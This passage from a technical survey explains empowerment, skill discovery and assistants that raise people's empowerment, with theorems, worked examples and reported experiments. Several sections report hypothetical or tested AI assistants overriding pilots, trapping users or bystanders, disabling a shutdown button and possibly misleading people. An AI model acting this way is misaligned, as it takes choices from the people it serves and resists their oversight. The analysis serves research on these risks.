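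This robot loses almost nothing if the labels are kept equally likely, as they are in DIAYN. Ji and colleagues give an example with a larger loss, in which two equally likely labels achieve 0.311 bits and the best unequal probabilities achieve 0.322. The loss disappears if the labels form a continuous range, because a skill that needs more practice can take up more of the range.

### Corners that more skills will not find

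Now suppose the robot can't wait in the hall but has a revolving door as well as the two ordinary ones. The revolving door leads back to the hall half the time, and to the kitchen and the library a quarter of the time each. A robot that always uses this door spends 18% of its discounted future in the hall and 41% in each of the other rooms. No other policy spends as much time in the hall, so this policy is a corner, and it is the best one if someone later rewards the robot for being in the hall.

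A robot that maximises mutual information never learns the revolving-door policy. The repertoire with the most mutual information uses L and R with equal probability, and their average is C. L and R each lie 0.9 bits from C, but the revolving-door policy lies only 0.04 bits away, so practising it would lower the mutual information. Even with a hundred labels, the robot would learn only copies of L and R. When the reward for being in the hall arrives, the robot's best skill collects 0.1 instead of 0.18. A higher-level controller that switches between skills wouldn't help, because both skills leave the hall at once.

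The repertoire does visit all three rooms. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) proves that a repertoire with the highest mutual information reaches every state that some policy can reach. But a repertoire can visit every room and still miss some useful ways of dividing time among them.

Eysenbach and colleagues show that an agent can miss many corners. With $|S|$ states, the average's $|S|-1$ free coordinates and the skills' common distance from it make $|S|$ unknowns. Each skill adds one equation, since it must lie at exactly that distance. Once there are $|S|$ skills, their equations determine all the unknowns, and another corner could lie at the same distance only by coincidence. Apart from such coincidences, the agent learns at most $|S|$ different skills, while the shape can have up to $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. In a building with ten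 rooms and four actions, the agent would learn at most ten skills, while the shape could have up to about a million corners.

Two simple fixes also fail. In a worked example by Eysenbach and colleagues, including the agent's actions in the mutual information yields only three of the six corners. Training a separate policy for each combination of a state and an action can miss the best policy for a reward that covers several states. Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no algorithm that finds every corner. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) later proposed PWSEP, an algorithm based on Wasserstein distance that in theory discovers all the policies that could be optimal starting points.

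### The best start against an adversary

The average of the skills can be useful even when none of the skills is the right one. Eysenbach and colleagues prove this for a game with three moves:

1. The agent chooses a starting occupancy $\rho$ without knowing the reward.
2. An adversary looks at $\rho$ and chooses any reward function $r$.
3. The agent learns $r$ and moves to a new occupancy $\rho^*$.

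The agent's cost is its regret at the new occupancy plus a penalty for having moved:

$$\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]}_{\text{regret}}\;+\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho).$$

The agent chooses $\rho^*$ to minimise this cost. According to the theorem, the $\rho^*$ with the lowest worst-case cost is the average of the skills that maximise mutual information, and its worst-case cost equals the maximum mutual information, in nats.

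The agent can always move to the best corner for the new reward, which removes the regret and leaves only the penalty. The sum of its regret and penalty therefore need never exceed the divergence of the furthest corner from its starting point $\rho$. The adversary can always force the sum to be that large by picking the furthest corner $\rho^+$ and giving each state the reward $\log\rho^+(s)-\log\rho(s)$. With this reward, an agent that stops short of the corner loses at least as much reward as it saves in penalty. The agent should thus start from the point whose furthest corner is as near as possible. By a classical result in information theory, this point is the average A.

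| Starting behaviour in the building where waiting is possible | Shares of hall, kitchen, library | Worst-case cost, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 1, 0, 0 | infinite |
| Toss a coin between the doors at once | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 3.32 |
| Spend equal time in each room | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Average of the three skills | 0.42, 0.29, 0.29 | 1.26 |

The robot can follow the last row by picking one of its skills at random at the start of each episode, or by using a single policy that waits with probability 0.85 at each step and otherwise picks a door at random.

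In *SEMDICE*, Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025) cite the theorem in support of training agents to maximise state entropy. The start with the highest state entropy is the same as the average of the skills if the agent can spend all its time in any one state, because the shape is then the full triangle and its centre is equal time in each room. The two starts differ in this building because the robot can't avoid the hall entirely, and equal time has a worst-case penalty of 1.58 bits. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues' agents adapted to later tasks more efficiently than agents trained by other entropy methods, but the experiments didn't test whether the average of the skills would be a better start.

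#### What the penalty assumes

The theorem depends heavily on its penalty for moving. Suppose the robot starts at A and the reward is 1 for being in the kitchen. The robot could spend 90% of its time there, but its best choice is 53%, because moving further would add more to the penalty than to the reward. If the reward were 10, it would spend close to 90% of its time there. The theorem covers both cases because the adversary can set the reward arbitrarily high, but the scale of a real reward would determine how far the agent adapts.

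The penalty also assumes that a large change in occupancy is hard to make. A robot that always goes right has to change only one decision to go left, but its penalty would be infinite because its starting occupancy gives the kitchen a share of zero.

Eysenbach and colleagues show that adapting under this penalty amounts to one step of *natural gradient descent*, a learning method that measures the size of each change by how much it alters a distribution. Here the distribution is over states, while the usual version for policies uses a distribution over actions, which is much easier to estimate. To take the step exactly, an agent would need to know how each change to its policy affects how often it visits each state, and it would probably have to explore to find out. Eysenbach and colleagues also suggest seeing the penalty as a safeguard against relying too much on a few noisy reward samples.

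The model also gives each skill its own parameters. In practice, one network usually produces all the skills, and it may be unable to represent some of the policies in the shape.

### Empowerment as a radius

The theorem of Eysenbach and colleagues concerns an agent that always starts in the same place. Ji and colleagues apply the same construction to each state in turn and compare the results. They define the potential empowerment of a state $s_0$ as the capacity from the choice of skill to the state in which the agent finds itself when it stops. It stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so the chance of stopping in a state equals the state's share in the occupancy measure. If $\mathcal P(s_0)$ is the set of occupancies achievable from $s_0$, their Theorem 4.1 states that

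$$\mathcal E(s_0)=\min_{q}\ \max_{\rho\in\mathcal P(s_0)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,q).$$

The best $q$ is the point that minimizes the distance to its furthest corner, as in the game with the adversary. Empowerment is therefore the radius of the region the agent can reach. In the hall, the radius is 1.26 bits if the robot can wait and 0.9 bits if it has the revolving door instead. In the locked kitchen, the region is a single point, so the radius is zero.

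Ji and colleagues describe highly empowered states as central, and they calculated empowerment in small grids to illustrate this. In an open 5-by-5 room, the middle cell had the highest value. In another grid, the agent needed a key from the top of a hallway to enter some areas. An agent rewarded for its potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the grid. The same cell was less empowered without the key.

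Even these small grids required an approximation, because a grid of 25 cells with five actions can have up to $5^{25}$ corners, or about $3\times10^{17}$. Ji and colleagues found some of them by drawing 500 random reward functions for each starting cell and solving for the best occupancy each time. They then used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the best probabilities for these corners. The result is a lower bound on empowerment that improves with more corners.

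In this theorem, a state is central if a large region is reachable from it. Klyubin and colleagues used a different measure of centrality in their maze, where they compared empowerment with how close a state is to other states on average.

The game with the adversary also gives an agent no reason to seek a large radius. In that game, the radius is the worst-case penalty for adapting, so a more empowered state has a higher penalty. A robot locked in the kitchen has no penalty, because the game measures its regret against the best it could do from there. Showing that empowered states are useful requires a measure that scores an agent higher for having good options.

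### Empowerment as time saved

Lemma 4.2 gives the same quantity a second meaning in terms of *hitting time*, which here is the number of attempts until one ends in a particular state. Each attempt starts from $s_0$ and stops at a random time. Empowerment compares an agent that draws a new skill for every attempt with one that commits to a single skill:

$$\mathcal E(s_0)=\max\ \mathbb E_{z,s_+}\Big[\log \mathbb E[H(s_0\to s_+)]-\log \mathbb E[H(s_0\to s_+\mid z)]\Big].$$

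Here $H$ is the number of attempts, $z$ is the skill and $s_+$ is the state in which the agent stops. The maximum is over all sets of skills. The proof uses the fact that an event with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ attempts on average. Substituting this turns the right-hand side into the ordinary formula for mutual information.

Suppose the robot in the hall has skills L and R and draws each half the time. An attempt ends in the kitchen with probability 0.45, so the robot needs 2.22 attempts on average to get there. If it commits to L, the probability is 0.9 and it needs 1.11. Committing therefore halves the number of attempts, a saving of 1 bit on a base-2 logarithmic scale. One attempt in ten ends in the hall whatever the skill, so committing saves nothing when the goal is the hall. Averaged over where L ends, the saving is 0.9 bits, which equals the radius found earlier.

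This reading explains why doorways score highly. Ji and colleagues added a wall with an opening to an 8-by-8 grid. With $\gamma=0.95$, empowerment was highest around the opening, where the choice of side strongly affects which cells the agent can reach soon. With $\gamma=0.5$, the agent looks only a few steps ahead, and the centres of the two halves also scored highly.

Hitting times don't work in continuous spaces, where an agent almost never lands on an exact point. For these spaces, Ji and colleagues define a related form of empowerment in which the agent keeps drawing new skills without returning to the start. This form equals the average amount by which committing to the first skill reduces temporal distance.

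However, a robot can save a large proportion of the time and still be slow. Suppose it can step onto either of two conveyor belts, one leading to the kitchen and the other to the library, and then can't get off. Its empowerment is 0.9 bits whether the belts take one step or ten, because its position on a belt already shows which one it chose. But if someone asks for the kitchen, the robot spends 90% of its discounted future there with the one-step belts and only 35% with the ten-step belts.

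### A guarantee for evenly distributed rewards

Theorem 4.3 bears most directly on later goals. It concerns an agent that has learned a set of skills, receives a complete reward function and then runs the best skill for it. Each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the variance is the same for every state, no state is more likely than another to be valuable, and every direction in the space of reward functions is equally likely.

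Ji and colleagues set the variance to $1/b(s)$, where $b$ is a reference distribution over the states, such as one that weights them equally. This makes the result less sensitive to how the designer describes the states. If the designer splits a room into two halves, gives each half of the room's weight, and every skill divides its time equally between them, the distribution of returns stays the same.

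The agent's average reward after it has chosen a skill is

$$J(s_0)=\mathbb E_r\Big[\max_z\ \mathbb E_{\rho_z}[r]\Big]\ \ge\ \frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx 0.80.$$

The guarantee is about 0.34 units of reward per bit of mutual information. The rewards average zero, so an agent with a single fixed policy also averages zero, and $J$ is what the agent gains by choosing among its skills once it knows the reward. Like POWER, $J$ averages the best achievable value over a distribution of rewards, but $J$ counts only skills that the agent has already learned.

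The proof has two steps. Let $u_z$ be the difference between the occupancy of skill $z$ and the average occupancy, with each state's difference divided by $\sqrt{b(s)}$.

1. After seeing the reward, the agent can do at least as well as the better of two options, skill $z$ and a skill drawn at random. Both options average zero, so the better of the two averages half the typical gap between them. For normal rewards this is $\|u_z\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$, where $\|u_z\|$ is the length of the vector $u_z$. Skills that differ more in occupancy thus guarantee a larger gain.
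2. Mutual information is at most $c$ times the typical length of $u_z$. Skills with high mutual information must therefore differ a lot in occupancy.

As a small example, suppose two reliable doors lead to two rooms, and ignore the time the robot spends in the hall. The variance of each room's reward is 2, the mutual information is 1 bit, and both $u_z$ have length 1. Step 1 guarantees a gain of at least 0.40, and step 2 lowers this guarantee to 0.34. The actual gain is 0.80, the average of the larger of two independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 2.

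The guarantee gets looser as the number of rooms grows. With eight reliable doors to eight rooms, the guarantee is 1.03 but the actual gain is 4.03. It also gets looser as control weakens. If each of two doors leads to the intended room with probability 0.6, as for the robot with worn wheels, the mutual information is 0.03 bits and the guarantee is 0.01. The actual gain is 0.16, a fifth of the gain with two reliable doors, although the mutual information is less than a thirtieth as large. Ji and colleagues found both patterns in their calculations. Their guarantee is most informative where an agent has strong control over a few distinct outcomes.

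When the later tasks are unknown, researchers often assume that the rewards of different states are independent. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) studies what an agent should learn about states so that it can act well on a new reward immediately. The answer is the same for random normal rewards, a single randomly placed goal and a few scattered rewards, but it may change if the rewards of different states are related. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that a standard way of representing a new reward is best on average if the rewards of all states are independent, and derives different representations for other normal distributions.

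#### Less empowerment, better adaptation

A higher guarantee doesn't imply a higher reward. Suppose the robot must choose where to wait in a building with five final rooms. From one landing, two reliable doors lead to two of the rooms. From another, three unreliable doors lead to the remaining three. Each of these takes the robot to the intended room with probability 0.8 and to each of the other two in that group with probability 0.1. The rewards of the five rooms are independent and normally distributed with variance 5.

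| Waiting place | Empowerment | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reliable doors | 1 bit | 0.34 | 1.26 |
| Three unreliable doors | 0.66 bits | 0.23 | 1.32 |

The robot should wait by the unreliable doors, even though all five rooms are equally likely to be valuable. The actual gain is proportional to the differences between the skills' occupancies, but mutual information depends on the ratios of those occupancies, so it gives heavy weight to outcomes that are impossible under one skill and likely under another.

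Ji and colleagues make the same point with doors that work with probability 23/30. They get a reversal partly because they scale the variance of the rewards to the number of rooms, which is two in one case and three in the other. If all the rewards have the same variance, the two reliable doors give a slightly larger gain, 0.56 standard deviations against 0.55 for the three unreliable ones. If the unreliable doors work with probability 0.8, the reversal occurs even with equal variances.

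### Many bits on a short shelf

In continuous worlds, the guarantee does not hold at all for rewards that change gradually with position. Ji and colleagues show that if a robot can reach any of $K$ final states with certainty, its empowerment is $\gamma\log K$ (Proposition G.1). A continuous space contains infinitely many points, so empowerment can be infinite.

In Proposition G.2, all these final states lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of one point. If the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the returns of any two skills differ by at most $2\gamma\epsilon$, however many skills there are. Since $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small and $K$ arbitrarily large, empowerment can grow without limit while choosing among the skills brings almost no benefit.

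For example, a robot could either enter one of two rooms 10 metres apart or park at an exact spot on a shelf 2 centimetres long. The reward changes by at most one unit per metre, and $\gamma=0.9$.

| Choice | Empowerment | Largest possible difference in return |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 0.9 bits | 9 |
| 1,000 spots on the shelf | 9.0 bits | 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 spots on the shelf | 17.9 bits | 0.018 |

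An agent that maximised empowerment would go to the shelf, and nearly every bit it gained there would be useless for such rewards.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 4.3, where neighbouring spots have independent rewards. If a million spots on the shelf had independent rewards, one of the rewards would almost certainly be very high, and being able to stop exactly there would be valuable. Fine control matters for some later goals, such as a robot putting a plug into a socket, but not for others, such as being in the right room.

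METRA addresses this underlying problem with Wasserstein distance. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (Durugkar, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) had already rewarded skills for the Wasserstein distance between where they started and where they led. In Atari games, its agents covered more distance than agents trained for diversity. Another approach is to add noise to the states that count, as in the SEE algorithm. With noise of a few centimetres, the shelf would be worth only a fraction of a bit. But choosing the amount of noise requires judging how precise later goals will be.

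Proposition G.2 shows only that worlds like this exist. Many continuous worlds may be better behaved, particularly if the agent's control is imprecise, but the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

### Rewards that vary in the wrong direction

The other assumption behind the guarantee is that rewards vary equally in all directions. Ji and colleagues replace it with an arbitrary normal distribution whose covariance matrix is $\Sigma$, after dividing out the reference weights. The matrix describes how much each state's reward varies and how the rewards of different states are related. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$, is the variance in the direction in which rewards vary least. Proposition H.1 then gives the weaker guarantee

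$$J^{\Sigma}(s_0)\ \ge\ \sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}\;\frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Only step 1 of the proof changes. The gap between two skills now depends on how much rewards vary in the direction in which the skills differ. In the worst case, the skills differ in the direction where rewards have the least variance.

Proposition H.2 shows that the gain itself can be zero. For any number of skills $K$, Ji and colleagues construct a world with mutual information $\gamma\log K$ and a reward distribution under which the agent gains nothing by choosing among its skills. They put all the variance of the rewards in a direction in which the skills don't differ. They fix the total variance in advance, so the gain isn't zero just because the rewards are small.

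To illustrate both results, suppose a robot can wait by a control panel or in a hall. At the panel, it can lock a display into any of eight settings. In the hall, it can enter the kitchen or the library, and the doors lock behind it. We compare two cases in which the rewards of these ten final states have a total variance of 10. In the first, each state has an independent reward with variance 1. In the second, the display has no effect on the reward, and the rewards of the kitchen and the library are equal and opposite, with variance 5 each.

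| Waiting place | Empowerment | Gain, even rewards | Gain, only the rooms matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control panel | 2.7 bits | 1.28 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.9 bits | 0.51 | 1.61 |

The panel has three times as much empowerment in both cases. With even rewards, the panel is the better place to wait, but if only the rooms matter, the robot gains nothing by waiting there. This formalizes the objection that capacity contains no term for goals.

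In between, the panel's gain shrinks gradually. If the settings have independent rewards with a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the panel's gain is 0.128, a tenth of what it was. The guarantee shrinks by the same factor if 0.01 is the smallest variance in any direction, because it is proportional to the square root of that variance.

A weak guarantee doesn't always mean poor performance, though. Suppose every room in a building has an independent reward, except for two cupboards that always share the same reward. No reward distinguishes the cupboards, so $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero and Proposition H.1 guarantees nothing. The robot may still do very well by choosing among the other rooms. Realistic goals often ignore many differences between states, so the guarantee will often be zero even when empowerment is useful.

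### How much of the AI Empowerment Hypothesis survives

Ji and colleagues call their theorem a "partial answer" to the hypothesis that empowerment motivates an agent, without reference to any task, to behave in ways that help with a range of goals. They have proved a version of it under the following assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states.
- The rewards of the states are independent and normal with mean zero, and all have the same variance when the reference weights are equal.
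- The agent is already in the state in question when the reward arrives, and has already learned the skills.
- It then knows the whole reward function and picks its best skill without error.

Under these assumptions, the agent's average gain from choosing among its skills is at least 0.34 units of reward per bit of mutual information. If the skills achieve the state's full capacity, the bound is 0.34 units of reward per bit of potential empowerment. If rewards are uneven but still vary in every direction, a smaller guarantee holds. If rewards don't vary in some direction, or if the world is continuous and the rewards are smooth, empowerment can be high while the gain is zero or nearly zero.

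The theorem concerns average value, one of the four ways of doing well later. It doesn't cover the speed of learning or the loss from travelling to an empowered state. An agent that has missed some corners can satisfy it without coming close to the best possible reward. The theorem of Eysenbach and colleagues doesn't fill these gaps. It makes no assumption about which rewards are likely, but it requires an agent that can redistribute its time with a penalty equal to the divergence, and it identifies a starting behaviour rather than a place to wait.

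The hypothesis is usually taken as a reason to seek states with more empowerment, but this does not hold as a general rule. The two landings show that a less empowered state can be better even when all the assumptions in the list hold. Moving to a more empowered state is certain to be safe only if the region reachable from there contains everything the agent could achieve from where it was, as in the simplest case that Tarsney considers. In that case, comparing the two regions is enough to show that the move is safe, without measuring empowerment in bits.

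## Helping a person whose goals are unknown

The guarantees so far apply to an agent that receives a reward function and then acts on it. An assistant, however, may never learn the goal of the person it helps. It can try to infer the goal from the person's behaviour, or it can increase the person's empowerment and leave the choice of goal to them.

### Clearing the way

*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer the person's goal picks B by mistake. A robot that increases the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It ignores A, which is too small for the person, and D, which leads to the same place as C.

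The assistant's reward is

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c\;\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h),$$

where $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. The first term covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

In a grid world, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person who always moved greedily towards a goal cell. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. Du and colleagues compared their method with assistants that kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after every move. The table gives success rates over 100 randomly placed goals and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

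| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

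Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the block stayed there. An assistant that increases empowerment would move the block because it limits where the person can go, but the person's route to the goal would be slower. The test favors empowerment, since the person always starts out trapped and the goals are random. The test supports empowerment as a fallback for an assistant with a poor list of candidate goals, but an assistant with a short and correct list does better without it.

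The other experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site between two flags. A copilot could change the player's commands. It received a reward for landing at the site but could not see where the site was. Calculating capacity would have been too slow for a copilot that learns while a person plays, so Du and colleagues instead simulated ten random continuations from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions. Like state entropy, this variance cannot separate control from noise, and they acknowledge that they assume equal noise everywhere.

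With a simulated pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time, the best copilot landed successfully in 30.7% of attempts with the bonus and 8.5% without it. With a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, the bonus made almost no difference. Then 20 people played 50 episodes with each type of copilot. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control higher too, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

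The bonus helped because it led the copilot to slow and stabilise the lander, which made it easier to steer. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing would have ended the pilot's ability to go anywhere else. The best weight in the simulations was 0.001, and the largest tested was 10. Both copilots also received a reward for landing, so the study shows that adding a small empowerment bonus helps when the kind of task is known, but not that empowerment can replace knowledge of the task.

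### Estimating influence from experience

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace the proxy with a learned estimate. Neural networks turn states and actions into lists of numbers, and training makes the product of two lists large when one situation really does lead to the other. The assistant's reward is

$$r(s,a^R,a^H)=\big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\big)^{\top}\psi(g).$$

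Here $a^R$ is the assistant's action, $a^H$ is the person's, and $g$ is a later state. Of the lists $\phi$ and $\phi'$, only $\phi$ takes the person's action into account. If training succeeds, the difference approximates how much knowing the person's action raises the log probability of the later state.

Suppose a person between two unlocked doors goes left half the time. Knowing that they went left raises the probability that they end up in the left-hand room from 0.5 to 1, so the assistant earns 1 bit. If both doors are locked, the person's choice changes nothing and the assistant earns 0. It also earns 0 if the person always goes left, because their choice is predictable. The reward is therefore a form of effective empowerment, and an assistant that relies on it gets no reward for unlocking a door that the person never tries. Myers and colleagues also study people who change their behaviour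 alongside the assistant, which could make such a door worth unlocking.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the same kind of estimate to AI agents that read and write text. Its method, EELMA, converts written observations and actions into lists of numbers, then estimates mutual information with InfoNCE. A network is given an action and several possible outcomes, and has to pick the one that really occurred. The better it does, the more the action must have influenced the outcome. With 64 candidates, the estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 64$, or 6 bits.

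The conversion matters because the same state can be described in many ways. "The door is open" and "an open door stands ahead" describe one state, but a program that counted sentences would count two. Song and colleagues therefore use games described in natural language, in which the wording of a state varies. Their estimator measures the influence of the AI agent, not of the person it works for. An overseer could use it to see how much an agent's actions shape events but, as with any such estimate, not whether that influence serves anyone's goals.

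### Power that the assistant will not let a person spend

A more ambitious argument for assistants of this kind is that plans for very different long-term goals begin in much the same way, because money, health, knowledge and influence help with almost any of them. The further ahead the assistant plans, and the more patient the person is, the more these plans agree. On this view, an assistant with a long horizon doesn't need a detailed model of the person's values, because making the person as powerful as possible is roughly what it would do if it knew their goal. Power also stays useful when the person's values change, whereas a model of those values goes out of date. Such an assistant would also protect the person's life, since a dead person has no influence, and would aim to give the person power over the assistant itself.

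But people usually gain power in order to use it. Suppose a person in the hall of the three-room building wants to enter the kitchen, where the door locks behind them. Their empowerment is 1 bit in the hall and 0 in the kitchen. An assistant that can hold the doors shut, and that calculates empowerment as if it will not interfere afterwards, scores higher if it holds them shut for one more step. The same calculation gives the same answer at each following step, so the assistant keeps holding them shut. The hall is the right place to wait for someone who doesn't have a goal yet, but this person already has one that the assistant doesn't know.

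Defenders of the argument can reply that the hovering copilot looked too few steps ahead. A lander with limited fuel has to land eventually for its pilot to keep any options. A longer horizon rules out delays that destroy options, but it does not help in the hall, where waiting removes no options and the kitchen door never reopens. Including the assistant's own behaviour in the calculation helps more, because a hall whose doors the assistant will never open is then worth 0 bits. Even then, the assistant may gain by opening them late.

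Another reply is to use empowerment only for the long term and a learned model of the person's values for the short term. The assistant then needs such a model after all, and someone still has to decide where the long term begins. The assistant also still has a reason to change the person, since someone who wants only power will never give it up for another goal. Defenders expect a capable assistant to find it easier to gather resources itself than to reshape a person's wishes, which may be true but is not guaranteed.

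### When helping one person costs another

The argument also considers the person in isolation. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, add a bystander whom the assistant has no instruction to help. They compare the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode under two assistants:

$$D_B=J_B(\text{reference assistant})-J_B(\text{trained assistant}).$$

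The reference assistant acts at random. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues tested assistants in 5-by-5 grids where a user and a bystander each walked to goals that moved to another cell once reached. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment three steps ahead or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant and report how often the bystander lost empowerment.

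| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The losses arose in several ways. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner. The assistant left the box where it was, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner and freeing the bystander would not have helped the user. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

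Freezing was much rarer under empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because they already assume a bystander who moves at random when calculating the user's empowerment, whereas an assistant that infers goals treats the bystander's movements as interference. The difference between the columns is significant only for the two most capable assistants. The rates count any decrease, however small, so they measure how often bystanders lost influence but not how much.

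Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander is certain to lose. Suppose the trained assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than the reference assistant does, by a total of at least $\eta$ over the discounted episode, and each such action harms the bystander by at least $\delta$. If everything else the assistant does benefits the bystander by less than $\eta\delta$, the bystander loses overall. The outcome depends on how often the assistant chooses such actions, so the same layout can be harmless with one assistant and harmful with another.

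In one trial, an assistant trained to maximise only the user's empowerment disempowered a bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. Training it to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum also gives the two people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues point out that nothing in the setting determines the right weights.

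### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put goals back into the measure without asking which one the person has. They start from a set of possible goals, each represented by the states in which it is fulfilled. For each goal $g$ they calculate a discounted form of attainment:

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } s \text{ fulfils } g,\\[2pt] 0&\text{if the episode ends in } s \text{ without fulfilling } g,\\[2pt] \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,[C_g(s')]&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

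The expectation is over the next state $s'$ if the person pursues $g$ and the assistant behaves as planned. *Individual power* combines these numbers over all goals:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

A person who can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty and without delay has $\log_2 k$ bits of individual power. POWER also covers many goals, but it assumes the agent pursues each one perfectly, whereas individual power uses a model of how the person really behaves, including their mistakes.

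Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions that they think such a measure should meet. Besides continuity and an independence condition like the one for opportunity sets, the main ones are these:

- Only the levels of attainment matter, not which goals they belong to.
- Power rises if any goal becomes more attainable.
- Adding a goal that the person cannot reach changes nothing.
- Shifting attainment from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
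- Delaying every goal by the same amount leaves the ranking of situations unchanged.
- Power over two unrelated parts of life adds up.

The last condition produces the logarithm. The preference for reliable goals makes $\zeta$ greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.

That preference matters, for example, when a person has to choose between the alcove, which guarantees the kitchen, and the hall, from which they reach the room they want with probability 0.6. Ignoring discounting, individual power with $\zeta=2$ is 0 bits in the alcove and $\log_2(0.36+0.36)$, or −0.47 bits, in the hall. The alcove therefore scores higher, even though the hall has the higher average attainment if both goals are equally likely. The hall scores higher only when $\zeta$ is below about 1.36. Individual power is thus the average chance of success on a logarithmic scale only when $\zeta=1$.

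#### An assistant that expects mistakes

Because the measure includes human error, more options are not always better. For example, if a person chooses the menu item they want $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as any particular other item, they get what they want 60% of the time with 6 items but only 13% with 50. Individual power with $\zeta=2$ falls from 1.09 bits to −0.22, while capacity rises from 2.58 bits to 5.64. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of items is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, or 6 in this example, where $\beta$ describes how reliably the person chooses.

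The assistant can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and each step of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.99. If the assistant obeys the first order, attainment is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. The assistant also has a motive to delay irreversible actions, because delay lets the person keep a choice for longer. It must eventually obey, because a person whose orders never take effect cannot attain anything. This partly answers the worry about the locked hall, though some bias towards delay remains.

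For several people, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

which gives extra weight to whoever has the least power. With $\xi=2$, no gain for three people who each have 1 bit can make up for taking a fourth person's only bit. An assistant with this objective would have a reason to free the bystander in the corner. Their full objective also adds up power over time and penalises uncertainty.

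The assistant might still oppose the people it serves. In one situation that Heitzig and Potham analyse, it usually disables a button that would destroy it, because the person would permanently lose its help, but it usually leaves a pause button working. They also expect that it might mislead people about each other's intentions if false beliefs made their goals easier to achieve. All these predictions come from small mathematical models or informal reasoning, and Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to later work.

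### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, ask how individual power is related to empowerment. They connect the two through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. Suppose the person's goal $G$ is one of $N$ equally likely goals, and an observer sees the sequence of states $\xi$ but not the goal. Goal revelation is $I(G;\xi\mid s)$, the number of bits that the observer learns about the goal on average. The three quantities form a chain:

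$$B(s)\;\le\;I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\;I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(s).$$

The right-hand term is the person's closed-loop empowerment over the whole path. The middle term is directed information, the influence that the person's actions actually have on the path, averaged over their possible goals. The left-hand term is a lower bound $B$ that depends only on individual power and the number of goals.

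**Directed information is at most empowerment.** Empowerment is the maximum over every way of behaving, and the person's own behaviour is one of them.

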